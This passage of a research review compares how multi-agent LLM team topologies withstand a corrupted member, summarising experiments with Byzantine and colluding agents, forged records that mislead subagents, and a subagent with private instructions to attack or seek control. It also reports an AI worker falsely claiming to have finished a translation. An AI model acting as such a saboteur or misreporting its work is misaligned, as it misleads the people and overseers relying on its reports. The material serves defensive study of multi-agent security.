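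The four chances are not really independent, though. The true figure would be lower if the same few tasks are vulnerable on every channel. It would be higher if the team usually survives one false message because a colleague still has the correct version, since a corrupted sender leaves nobody with it.

Some evidence suggests that the mesh's good result does not depend entirely on the attack being so small. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who tampered with three channels at once, avoiding two that a defender had protected. In the mesh, this attack succeeded only about 7% of the time. But if the three channels belong to different senders, each sender's true message can still reach the team by another route, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one agent lies to everyone.

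The debate experiments give another hint, because Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues took many of their questions from the same two public collections. Tampering with one channel changed at most about 7% of correct answers on average. A corrupted agent at the center of the star lowered honest agents' commonsense accuracy from 66.7% to 53.5%, a net loss of about a fifth of their correct answers. The gap is in the expected direction, but the models, instructions and scoring also differed, so it doesn't cleanly measure the difference between corrupting a channel and corrupting an agent.

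### With one corrupted specialist, an orchestrator helped little

Kavathekar and colleagues built a team of four specialist agents for each of five fields (news, education, finance, healthcare and law) and corrupted whole agents in these teams. The legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance, each with its own tools. In one attack, a "Byzantine" agent returns false or arbitrary results, or leaves results out. The term comes from research on computer networks in which some machines behave unpredictably.

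The teams ran in three arrangements from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agent teams. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator assigns each step. In Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed, repeating order. In Swarm, the current agent chooses which agent goes next, and all the agents see the same conversation. Round Robin is the closest to a chain and Swarm is the closest to a flat system, though neither is an exact match.

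The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as an unweighted average over ten models. Each model faced 50 tasks per attack and arrangement.

| Corruption | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Byzantine agent | 43.6 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Two agents that contradict each other | 9.8 | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Two agents that collude | 4.2 | 13.0 | 2.8 |

With one corrupted agent, the orchestrator's lead is less than four points, which could easily be chance. The lead is also inconsistent across models. Magentic-One had the lowest attack success rate for five of the ten models, Swarm for three and Round Robin for one, and there was a tie for lowest on the remaining model. Much of the gap between Magentic-One and Swarm comes from Llama-3.1-8B, for which the attack succeeded 34% of the time in Magentic-One and 70% in Swarm. Without that model, the averages are 44.7% for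 Magentic-One and 44.9% for Swarm.

This near-tie makes sense if no other agent can do a specialist's work. An orchestrator can detect that a report looks wrong, but if only the research agent can search the legal database, any retry goes back to the same agent.

The arrangements differed more clearly when two agents were corrupted, and Round Robin did worst in both tests. Kavathekar and colleagues counted collusion as successful only if both corrupted agents carried out their part. At least one carried out its part in 34.2% of runs in Round Robin, compared with 21.6% in Magentic-One and 22.2% in Swarm. Round Robin may have done worst because every agent gets a turn, including the corrupted ones, whereas an orchestrator or another agent in Swarm can pass over an agent causing trouble.

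The rates in different rows of the table are not comparable, because each attack has its own definition of success. The Byzantine attack counts as successful if the team produces misleading output or fails to complete the task. Teams often failed even without an attacker. On harmless tasks, GPT-4o made 79% of the necessary tool calls under the orchestrator, 49% in Round Robin and 44% in Swarm. Some failures counted as damage would therefore have happened anyway. A language model also judged the outcomes, and its agreement with human labels, measured by F1 score, was 80% for the Byzantine attack and 75% for the contradicting agents.

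The result was similarly close in a second software framework, CrewAI. On a safety score from 0 to 100 that combines all six attacks in the benchmark, teams with an orchestrator averaged 37.1 and sequential teams 36.0. This is only indirect evidence about corrupted members, because two of the six attacks use a single corrupted agent or a pair of agents that contradict each other, while three come from outside the team. The orchestrated teams scored higher for six of the seven models. The exception was again Llama-3.1-8B, which refused many more requests than the others and scored 91.5 in the sequential team.

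Kavathekar and colleagues warn that the orchestrator is a single point of failure, but none of their six attacks corrupts it. The hierarchy had a reliable agent at the top, as it did in the first comparison.

They also tried an agent that used only persuasion and took no harmful action itself. It failed in every field, model and arrangement. Persuasion alone did work in *NetSafe*, but the persuaders there had a different goal. It is probably easier to persuade a model to abandon a fact it recalls unreliably than to use a tool that deletes records.

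### When the user is the attacker, the order changes again

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a star, a chain and a mesh in which every agent was honest and the attacker was a user who asked the team to do something harmful. The results therefore show how often a team goes along with a harmful request, not how well it withstands a corrupted member.

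The harmful requests involved using a web browser, writing code or operating a desktop computer. The table gives the percentage of these requests that GPT-4o teams completed. The star, chain and mesh each had four specialists, but only the star had an orchestrator.

| Environment | Harmful tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 100 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
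| Code | 160 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Desktop | 44 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

The star was the worst arrangement in the browser environment but the best of the three teams in the other two. Hagag and colleagues suggest that browser specialists in a star comply because each receives only a small instruction, such as to fill in a form, and never sees the harmful goal. Agents in the mesh see the whole task, and the mesh team refused 78% of the browser requests at the planning stage, compared with 45% for the star.

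For code, the chain passes work from a designer to a coder, then a reviewer, then a tester. By the time a request reaches the coder, it may look like an ordinary specification. The chain refused only 8% of the code requests while planning.

Visibility of the whole task cannot be the full explanation. The mesh refused more of the code and desktop requests than the star at the planning stage, yet it completed slightly more of the harmful tasks. The desktop differences are also small in absolute terms, since the star completed four harmful tasks, the mesh six and the chain seven.

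How the team divided its work mattered as much as its topology. Hagag and colleagues kept the star and changed only the orchestrator's helpers. In the browser, the team completed 3% of harmful tasks when one helper carried out a single action at a time, and 38% when two specialists shared the tools. This difference is larger than the difference between the star and the mesh.

Changing the model could reverse the ranking. With Llama 70B, the mesh did worst, completing 36% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 35% for the star and 26% for the chain. With GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4o, the arrangements differed little in the browser and code tests because they completed so few harmful tasks. None completed more than 3% of the browser tasks. In code, the star completed no tasks however it divided its work, and in the test comparing topologies, the chain completed two of 160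 tasks and the other teams none. GPT-5.4 teams completed more of the desktop tasks, 11.4% for the chain and 6.8% each for the star and mesh.

A developer who fears misuse by customers can learn from these numbers, but shouldn't use them to decide how to contain a corrupted worker. Seeing the whole request helps an agent recognize a harmful goal, but not a false purchase date in a legitimate refund request. Hagag and colleagues list adversarial agents inside the system among the threats they did not study.

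### Why a chain can come first or last

The results differ most for the chain, which was best in *NetSafe* and worst in the customer-service experiment. In *NetSafe*, every agent knows the question, and each agent's answer counts equally toward the score. Distance from the attacker protects the agent at the far end of the chain, because the attacker's argument reaches it only if the four honest agents in between pass it on.

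The customer-service chain has to turn several agents' records into one decision. If a false date enters near the start, the honest agents further along may pass it on because they have no way to check it. Distance from the source of the error gives little protection, since the decision depends on the information passed along the chain. The software chains that Huang and colleagues tested, each with a single coder, are closer to this case.

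In a mesh, a liar can message every other agent directly. This does harm when the others already have what they need to answer, because listening to the liar can only make their answers worse. A mesh also gives a true message more routes to its destination, which helps when someone has tampered with one of them. Neither result shows that a mesh would do well when the only agent with access to a fact is lying.

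The evidence that hierarchies best withstand a corrupted member is weaker than the first comparison suggested. *NetSafe* did not test a hierarchy with an agent that combines the answers. In the customer-service experiment, the star was neither best nor worst when the attacker could use any channel, but it was worst when the attacker could use only the exposed ones. In *TAMAS*, the orchestrator had a small advantage when one specialist was corrupted, but most of its advantage over Swarm disappears when one model is left out.

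Across the experiments, topology mattered least when every agent could check the answer itself. The arithmetic scores in *NetSafe* fell by nearly the same amount in all five networks, and tampering rarely worked in any of the debate topologies that Li and colleagues tested. Giving two agents access to the same record may therefore help a team more than changing who sends messages to whom, but none of these experiments tested shared access directly.

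The table lists arrangements from least to most damage.

| Study | Corruption | Models | Ranking | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One working agent | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Hierarchical, flat, chain | Drop in the system's score |
| Yu and colleagues | One agent defending false answers | Mainly GPT-4o-mini | Facts: chain, complete, ring, tree, star. Arithmetic: no clear order | Honest agents' average accuracy |
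| Li and colleagues | One channel | Five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Customer service: mesh best, chain worst | Correct decisions that turn wrong |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | One specialist | Ten models | Near-tie: orchestrator 43.6%, fixed turns and handoffs 47.4% each | Misleading output or failed task |
| Hagag and colleagues | None; the user is malicious | GPT-4o | Browser: mesh, chain, star. Code: star, mesh, chain | Harmful tasks completed |

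## When does an orchestrator stop a corrupted worker's error, and when does it pass it on?

An orchestrator has the authority to overrule a worker, but it can recognize a false report only if it has something to compare the report with, such as another worker's answer to the same question, the original evidence, or the result of a test.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this with a simulated team. One agent tried to talk a worker into a wrong answer. The worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, which turned reports into a final answer. The aggregator could not see the conversation or the source text. The study tested five models from three companies as the aggregator, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.

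When the worker was honest, the aggregators made no errors in 780 runs. When the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 runs. Wang and Mannby then gave the aggregators the source text as well. The workers were still reporting falsehoods, but the aggregators again made no errors in 780 runs.

The same models almost always failed without the source and never failed with it, so missing evidence caused the failures, not poor judgment. However, the questions were easy because each had two possible answers and a short invented passage stated the right one, whereas real evidence is often longer and less clear.

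For some work, testing the output is more useful than examining the evidence. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system in which AI workers translate programs between programming languages. A worker sometimes reports that it has finished when it hasn't, and may keep doing so despite complaints from the checker. The system therefore checks the output against the requirements, whatever the worker reports. This prevents a bad translation from being accepted, but if the worker is corrupted, the orchestrator still needs another worker to do the translation.

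An orchestrator can also spread an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one worker's mistake may stay local if the orchestrator checks workers' reports against independent evidence, but becomes global if the orchestrator sends the same false premise to all of them. Suppose the supervisor of the refund team hears from the database agent that an order is 20 days old, and asks the policy agent whether a 20-day-old order qualifies. The policy agent says yes. The supervisor now has two reports that agree, but the second contains no new information about the order's age.

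### Three workers, one of them always wrong

Suppose three workers answer the same yes-or-no question and the orchestrator takes the majority answer. Each honest worker is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all three are honest, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, because all three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1).

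If one worker is always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are right, because the corrupted worker's vote creates a wrong majority whenever either of them is wrong. The chance that both are right is 0.9² = 81%, which is much better than following the corrupted worker but worse than the 90% from asking a single honest worker.

With more than two possible answers, an honest worker's mistake will seldom match the corrupted worker's answer. In the 18% of cases where exactly one honest worker is wrong, the orchestrator will then usually receive three different answers. It can detect a problem from this disagreement, though it still can't tell which answer is right.

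A reliable way to check answers would help more than extra votes. An orchestrator that can recognize a correct answer succeeds whenever at least one of the two honest workers is right, which happens 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time.

Counting how often each worker disagrees with both of the others would also help the orchestrator. In a team of three honest workers, each does so on about 9% of yes-or-no questions. A worker that is always wrong disagrees with two honest teammates on 81%, so the orchestrator should soon identify it. A saboteur that lies only when it matters would be much harder to find.

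None of this works if only the corrupted worker has the deciding fact, as can happen in the customer-service team that Li and colleagues tested. The result then depends entirely on whether the orchestrator accepts the worker's report.

An orchestrator that doubts its workers also holds up some true reports. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 reports are false, and the orchestrator questions 80% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It would stop 8 false reports and hold up about 50 true ones. If it can't check a questioned report another way, it has to refuse the request or pass it to a person.

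### Workers that share a model make the same mistakes

The 97.2% figure depends on workers making mistakes independently, but many teams run every worker on the same model. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of approve-or-reject question, such as whether a program is correct. They estimated how strongly two voters' errors are correlated, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they coincide as often as the voters' error rates allow.

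When the same model voted repeatedly, with some randomness in its output, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes brought almost no improvement. Freely downloadable models from different families did better, but their errors still had an average correlation of about 0.6.

Li and Hai also give a formula for the error rate of a majority vote as the number of voters grows without limit:

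error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of each voter, ρ is the correlation between any two of them, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and a typical correlation of ρ = 0.6, an unlimited number of workers would be wrong about 4.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three independent workers. The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, which real teams are not.

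In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models from different companies decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right 82.9% of the time.

Kota gave all three models the same search results, which caused some of the shared errors. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the articles mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Agents that read the same incomplete evidence can agree on a wrong answer, even if their models have nothing in common.

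Larger panels have the same problem. By one estimate in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

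The effect of shared mistakes is less obvious when one worker is corrupted. The table gives the chance that the majority answers a yes-or-no question correctly when each honest worker is right 90% of the time.

| Team | Honest workers err independently | Honest workers always err together |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest workers | 97.2% | 90% |
| Two honest, one always wrong | 81% | 90% |

When workers share a model, adding more honest workers doesn't make the majority more accurate. But in a team of three with one saboteur, sharing a model raises the majority's accuracy from 81% to 90%, because the two honest workers always vote the same way. The gain holds only if the saboteur is the only worker affected. A forged web page that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others too, leaving the team without an honest majority.

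An orchestrator that receives only two answers can't take a majority. In the debate system that Huang and colleagues tested, the judge had to choose between the two debaters on the strength of their arguments.

### Reading the evidence through a weaker model

Orchestrators often delegate reading to a cheaper model and receive only its report of the evidence. Wang and Mannby studied this in two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose main agent can start subagents. The agents had to answer 180 questions about invented facts by searching a folder of records. The experimenters had planted forgeries in the folder, but the genuine record was always there too.

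Each forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could notice. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the catalog line found on every genuine record. In one version, the forgery was a note in a senior archivist's name claiming that people had misread the record. In another, five forged documents supported the same false claim.

The subagents became corrupted members only because they accepted a forged file as true. They were not malicious, and the attacker had no access to them. The table shows how many of the 180 false claims each setup adopted.

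| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weaker model reads the files | Strong model delegates to weaker one | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |

With the archivist's note, the team with the strong orchestrator was only slightly safer than the weaker model alone. Repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time, so the difference between 20 and 22 means little. Delegation did no harm when the subagent was as strong as the orchestrator, or when the subagent was weaker but the folder contained no forgeries.

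In the test with five documents, the team adopted 75 false claims, fewer than the 136 that the weaker model adopted alone, but it was still far less safe than the strong model reading the documents itself. Wang and Mannby's conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent is therefore too strong for this test.

Part of the reason is that the subagents' reports left out warning signs. In the five-document test, the strong model noted that the forgery lacked catalog details in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but the subagent's report included this warning in only 96. The team adopted the false claim in 54 of the 84 runs where the report omitted the warning (64%) and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it (22%), so the orchestrator was also at fault. With the archivist's note, the team did not make clearly fewer errors when the report included the warning.

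Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation also removes the opportunity to check. The Claude Code orchestrator took 6.3 steps with its tools when it read the five-document folder itself and 3.2 when it delegated. This is weak evidence, because Wang and Mannby had removed the orchestrator's file tools in the delegation test, so it couldn't have opened the records. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a single search could settle the question.

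A simple warning helped as much as better evidence. In a smaller test, the team adopted 15 of 40 false claims by default, 3 when the subagent had to quote the original record, and 1 when the instructions warned only that the files might be unreliable. The test was too small to show which remedy works better. It also counted only accepted false claims, so it doesn't show how many true reports a suspicious orchestrator would reject.

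Reading the files directly does not protect an orchestrator against a good forgery. Wang and Mannby also planted a notice, this time without the two flaws, stating that someone had amended the earlier record. Claude Opus 5 adopted 175 of the 180 false claims when it read the files itself and 173 when it delegated. GPT-5.6-sol, the strong model in Codex, adopted all 180 either way. Even when the notice had the flaws, GPT-5.6-sol adopted 172. Organizations do correct their records, so believing such a notice isn't unreasonable. An orchestrator with access to the evidence can catch a worker that misreports it, but needs another source to discover that the evidence itself is false.

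### Collecting reports without comparing them

Some orchestrators receive several reports and never compare them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much comparison helps against ordinary errors, with no attacker. In both its "independent" and "centralized" teams, workers report to one agent at the top and not to each other. The independent team's aggregator only joins the results together, while the centralized team's orchestrator first cross-checks the workers' reasoning.

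The study's best-known figures are error growth of 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralized ones. These are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not failure rates, and they are based on the text in the agents' logs.

For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues report that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Their average success rates give a similar picture:

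| System | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent workers, results joined | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralized, with an orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Peers who debate | 47.7% | 0.98 |

The orchestrator's checks brought the team back to about the level of one agent working alone. Teams whose agents checked each other did just as well, so the benefit probably came from the checking and not from having an orchestrator. The centralized teams also exchanged many more messages than the independent ones, which may explain some of the difference between them.

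Checking worked best where results were easy to compare. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where much of the output is numerical. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent.

In practice, orchestrators often seem to accept results without checking them. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines 147 logs of agents working on research questions and software repairs, and describes 78 of them as showing an orchestrator that accepted a single result without cross-checking it. Nobody had attacked these systems, so the logs show only an opening that an attacker could use.

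The count also seems to include different kinds of failure. In the published example, the orchestrator planned four searches but answered at the second step without running any of them, claiming to know the answer "from the literature", so it had no worker's result to accept. The software-repair logs come from a single agent with no workers.

In a separate experiment, Bappy and colleagues attacked a simulated pipeline of ten agents, using three different models. In one attack, the orchestrator received poisoned plans and fake approvals from the agents meant to review the work. It went ahead without verification in 79% to 83% of runs, depending on the model. This is a harsher test than corrupting one worker, because the attack also falsified the reviews.

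Across all 1,080 attack runs, covering four types of attack, the pipeline seldom recovered once an attack had succeeded. The best recovery rate for any combination of model and attack was 22%. Bappy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the architecture and hardly on the model, but they tested only one architecture. They also call prompt injection the most effective attack, although its success rates of 61% to 72% are the lowest of the four.

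### What happens when the final check sees only verdicts

A system with several checks can still fail if the last check relies only on the verdicts of the others. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated finance team of seven specialists, all running on GPT-4o-mini. A transfer request goes through policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks, and a decision gate then rejects it if any required specialist objects.

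They corrupted one specialist at a time and ran 50 requests that triggered the corruption in each case.

| Corrupted specialist | What it did | Attack success | Harm amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | Changed stock prices | 44% | 3.4 |
| Risk assessor | Lowered risk ratings | 88% | 4.6 |
| Customer service | Redirected transfers to another account | 42% | 3.7 |
| Average | | 58% | 3.9 |

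Corrupting the risk assessor did the most damage. A false low rating removes an objection that would have stopped the transfer, and other specialists use the rating when they judge the request. The gate's rules are based on objections, so a missing objection has the same effect as a justified approval.

Rahman and colleagues count an attack as successful if the corruption was triggered, nothing blocked the run and the team completed the task. They do not also require the final result to be harmful, so the 58% is best read as how often the team finished the task with false information in circulation, not as the share of requests that ended in a bad transfer.

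Harm amplification measures how far the effects spread. Rahman and colleagues run each request twice, once clean and once with the corrupted agent, and score how much each agent's output changed. The score combines two AI judges' ratings with a rule-based comparison of numbers, wording, names and approvals. Local harm is the corrupted agent's score, and global harm is the sum of all the agents' scores:

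harm amplification = global harm / local harm

Global and local harm both include the corrupted agent, so the ratio of global to local harm can't fall below 1. In the stock-price test, local harm was 0.16 and global harm was 0.55, a ratio of 3.4. The other agents accounted for the remaining 0.39 of global harm. An average ratio of 3.9 means the other agents' outputs changed, in total, 2.9 times as much as the corrupted agent's.

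This shows that the effects weren't confined to one specialist, but the exact size is hard to interpret. Language models often vary their wording between runs, and the formula doesn't subtract this variation. A subtle lie also produces a small local score, which makes the ratio larger. In the stock-price test, one defense reduced the ratio from 3.4 to 1.5 because local harm rose, while global harm stayed at 0.55.

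HARP has no flat team or plain chain for comparison, so its results can't show whether a hierarchy spreads harm more than they do.

### A trusted label can outweigh a contradiction

When reports conflict, an orchestrator may decide which to believe based on who sent it. In Wang and Mannby's tests, models adopted a false report in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as a subagent's result, but in only 18 of 39 (46%) when the same report arrived as a message from a peer.

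*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how labels on subagents affect an orchestrator. In its 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator can change files only through four subagents. One has private instructions to ignore a risk, carry out an attack or seek control, while the other three work for the user. In one task, the user wants to free up disk space with a cleaning tool that will delete every cache directory. The orchestrator may be shown each subagent's model, its tier (top or cheaper), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Some of these labels are false.

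Orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on the team's actions. The risky response determined what the team did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

The labels may not account for the whole difference. Each scenario has 63 versions, exactly the number of combinations of seven labelings, three goals for the risky subagent and three rules about how many subagents to consult, so the underlying models could not also be varied separately. In the published example for family labels, the true and false labels come with different sets of models.

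Mao and colleagues also looked at runs in which another subagent contradicted the risky one. Orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of these cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and software, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. But such conflicts were fairly rare. They list 760 runs, out of 27,826, in which the risky subagent stayed in control after a contradiction.

More often, the orchestrator received no contradicting evidence. This happened in 73.2% of tasks when it could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. Consulting all four also brought more support for the risky advice, which appeared in 64.5% of tasks, up from 39.0%. An orchestrator that counted opinions might therefore have become more confident in the wrong answer.

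When the orchestrator had consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. A language model judged these runs, and its judgments agreed reasonably well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

Verifying the labels does not fully solve the problem, because a subagent with a genuine label can still give bad advice. In a test with one orchestrator model, final harm rose in all three software environments when the system guaranteed that the labels were genuine.

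### Conditions for a working filter

To stop the error, the orchestrator needs a source that the corrupted worker doesn't control. In the refund team, a supervisor that can open the order will probably catch a database agent that reports 20 days instead of 40. It won't notice if someone has changed the date in the order itself, unless it also has the customer's receipt or a payment record. A second database agent would help if only the first has a corrupted prompt, but both would pass on a false date from the same order.

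A subagent from a different model family may help when the problem is judgment rather than access to a fact. In tests by Mao and colleagues, orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from a subagent of the same model family, and in 3.3% when it came from a subagent of another family. The researchers did not assign corrections at random, so other differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap.

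The software also has to deliver the workers' reports to the orchestrator. The orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode, one of the three environments, but in only 20.0% in OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every subagent the orchestrator asked for. A developer who adds a second worker should therefore check that its full answer reaches the orchestrator.

The timing of a check matters as much as its quality. When all four subagents had responded and the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came after the first action. Once a dangerous action was complete, the team repaired the harm only 3.9% of the time. The refund supervisor should therefore open the order before the transaction agent releases the money.

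Finally, the orchestrator itself must be uncorrupted. Chen and colleagues obtained harmful answers to between 22.6% and 27.0% of harmful prompts when one Analyzer was unaligned and the Synthesizer was honest, but to 52.8% when the Synthesizer was the unaligned agent.

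## Why does a corrupted centre do more damage than a corrupted member at the edge?

In a star, a corrupted hub reaches every other member, and none of them can check its claims against another colleague's view. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, used a formula from the social sciences to predict the size of this effect, then tested the prediction on teams of language-model agents.

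Their agents debate as equals. Each answers the same question, and the hub differs from the leaves only in having more connections. This isolates the effect of position, but the hub has none of an orchestrator's authority.

### How one agent changes its mind

The formula is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. A belief here is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. In each round, an agent mixes its original belief, its current belief and its neighbors' current beliefs:

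bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

- bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief after round t.
- sᵢ is its prior belief, which it held before reading any messages.
- γᵢ (gamma) is its stubbornness, the weight it keeps on that prior, from 0 to 1.
- αᵢ (alpha) is its resistance to peers, also from 0 to 1. It divides the remaining weight between the agent's current belief and its neighbors' beliefs.
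- wᵢⱼ is the attention that agent i pays to neighbor j. An agent's attention weights add up to 1.

With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75, an agent puts 20% of the weight on its prior, 60% on its current belief and 20% on its neighbors. Suppose it starts certain an answer is wrong, and its only neighbor always insists the answer is right. The agent's belief in that answer rises to 20%, then 32%, then 39%, and levels off at 50%.

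The agents argue in ordinary language and report their probabilities without using the formula. Abedini and colleagues fit it to those reports afterward.

### Where the beliefs settle

Beliefs have settled when another round no longer changes them, so that bᵢ(t + 1) equals bᵢ(t). Call the settled belief b*ᵢ, and suppose that all honest agents have the same γ and α. Moving the current-belief term to the left and dividing by 1 − (1 − γ)α gives

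b*ᵢ = (1 − ψ)sᵢ + ψ Σⱼ wᵢⱼb*ⱼ

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

The peer pull, ψ (psi), is the weight on neighbors divided by the sum of the weights on neighbors and on the prior. In the example above, both weights are 0.2, so ψ is 0.5.

A fully stubborn attacker has γ = 1, so its belief stays at its prior whatever the other agents write. Its influence on them depends on how attached they are to their own priors. If the honest agents have no attachment (γ = 0), ψ is 1, and they all eventually adopt the attacker's belief, wherever the attacker sits in the network.

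Position then affects only how fast the attacker shifts the other agents' beliefs. Suppose each honest agent in a team of six updates its belief every round, giving half the weight to its current belief and splitting the other half equally among its neighbors. After ten rounds, an attacker at the hub of a star has moved the leaves 99.9% of the way to its own belief, while an attacker at a leaf has moved the hub 45% of the way and the other leaves 38%. In a complete network, where every agent is connected to every other, an attacker has moved the others 65% of the way.

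The centre also has more influence when no agent is attacking. If all six agents in a star have γ = 0 and the same α, the hub's starting opinion has half the weight in the final consensus and each leaf's has a tenth.

### One attacker in a team of six

Suppose the honest agents have a peer pull of 0.5 and divide their attention equally. The attacker is certain of one wrong answer, and the five honest agents start with no belief in it.

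If the attacker is the hub, each leaf's only neighbor has a belief of 1 in the wrong answer, so the leaf's own belief in that answer settles at ψ × 1 = 0.5.

In a complete network, each honest agent gives a share w = 0.2 of its attention to the attacker and the other 0.8 to honest colleagues, who all settle at the same belief x. This belief satisfies x = ψ[w + (1 − w)x], so x = ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w)). With ψ = 0.5, x is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

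If the attacker is a leaf, it can influence the other leaves only through the hub. The hub's belief c depends on the attacker and on the honest leaves, which settle at ψc. So c = ψ[w + (1 − w)ψc], which gives c = ψw / (1 − ψ²(1 − w)) = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The four honest leaves settle at half that value, 0.0625.

Abedini and colleagues define the attacker's share as its weight in the average final belief of all N agents, including its own.

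| Attacker's position | Share of the average | Six agents, ψ = 0.5, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N | 0.58 |
| Complete network | 1/N + (N − 1)wψ / [N(1 − ψ(1 − w))] | 0.31 |
| Leaf | 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / [N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))] | 0.23 |

The attacker's own belief adds 1/6, or 0.17, to the average in all three positions, which makes the positions look more alike than they are. Among the five honest agents alone, the average is 0.50 when the attacker is at the hub, 0.17 when it is in the complete network and 0.075 when it is at a leaf. By that measure, an attacker at the hub does three times as much damage as one in the complete network and almost seven times as much as one at a leaf.

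An attacker in a complete network also reaches all five colleagues directly. The gap between 0.50 and 0.17 therefore comes entirely from the missing links between the leaves. Without those links, a leaf has no honest colleague to listen to. Linking the five leaves in a ring, as Yu and colleagues probably did in their version of a star, would lower the hub's influence on each leaf from 0.50 to 0.25. That is still above the complete network's 0.17, which fits the star's larger loss on factual questions in their experiment.

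### Attention and team size do not weaken the hub

The hub's formula doesn't include the attention weight w because a leaf's attention weights must add up to 1 and the hub is its only neighbor. The hub therefore receives all of the leaf's attention, however poor the hub's arguments are. A leaf can protect itself only by giving less weight to peers altogether, which means a lower ψ. In the other two positions, the attacker competes with honest agents for attention and gains from being more persuasive than they are.

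The same difference appears when the team grows. The table keeps ψ at 0.5 and attention equal.

| Attacker's share | 6 agents | 11 agents | 21 agents | 101 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Complete network | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Leaf | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

As agents are added, the hub's share falls only because the attacker's own belief becomes a smaller part of the average. The new agents can't send anything to the existing leaves, so each leaf's situation is unchanged and the share levels off at ψ. In a complete network or at a leaf, the attacker becomes one source among many and its share falls toward zero.

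A persuasive attacker's influence may not be diluted this way. If it keeps 20% of its neighbors' attention however many neighbors it has, its share levels off at about 0.17 in a complete network and 0.06 at a leaf.

### What the agents did

Abedini and colleagues had each agent answer alone, then ran the agents in teams of six for ten rounds. Each team used one of six language models, none of them among today's strongest. Half of the 200 questions tested common sense, and the other half asked which of five software tools suited a request, giving only the tools' names.

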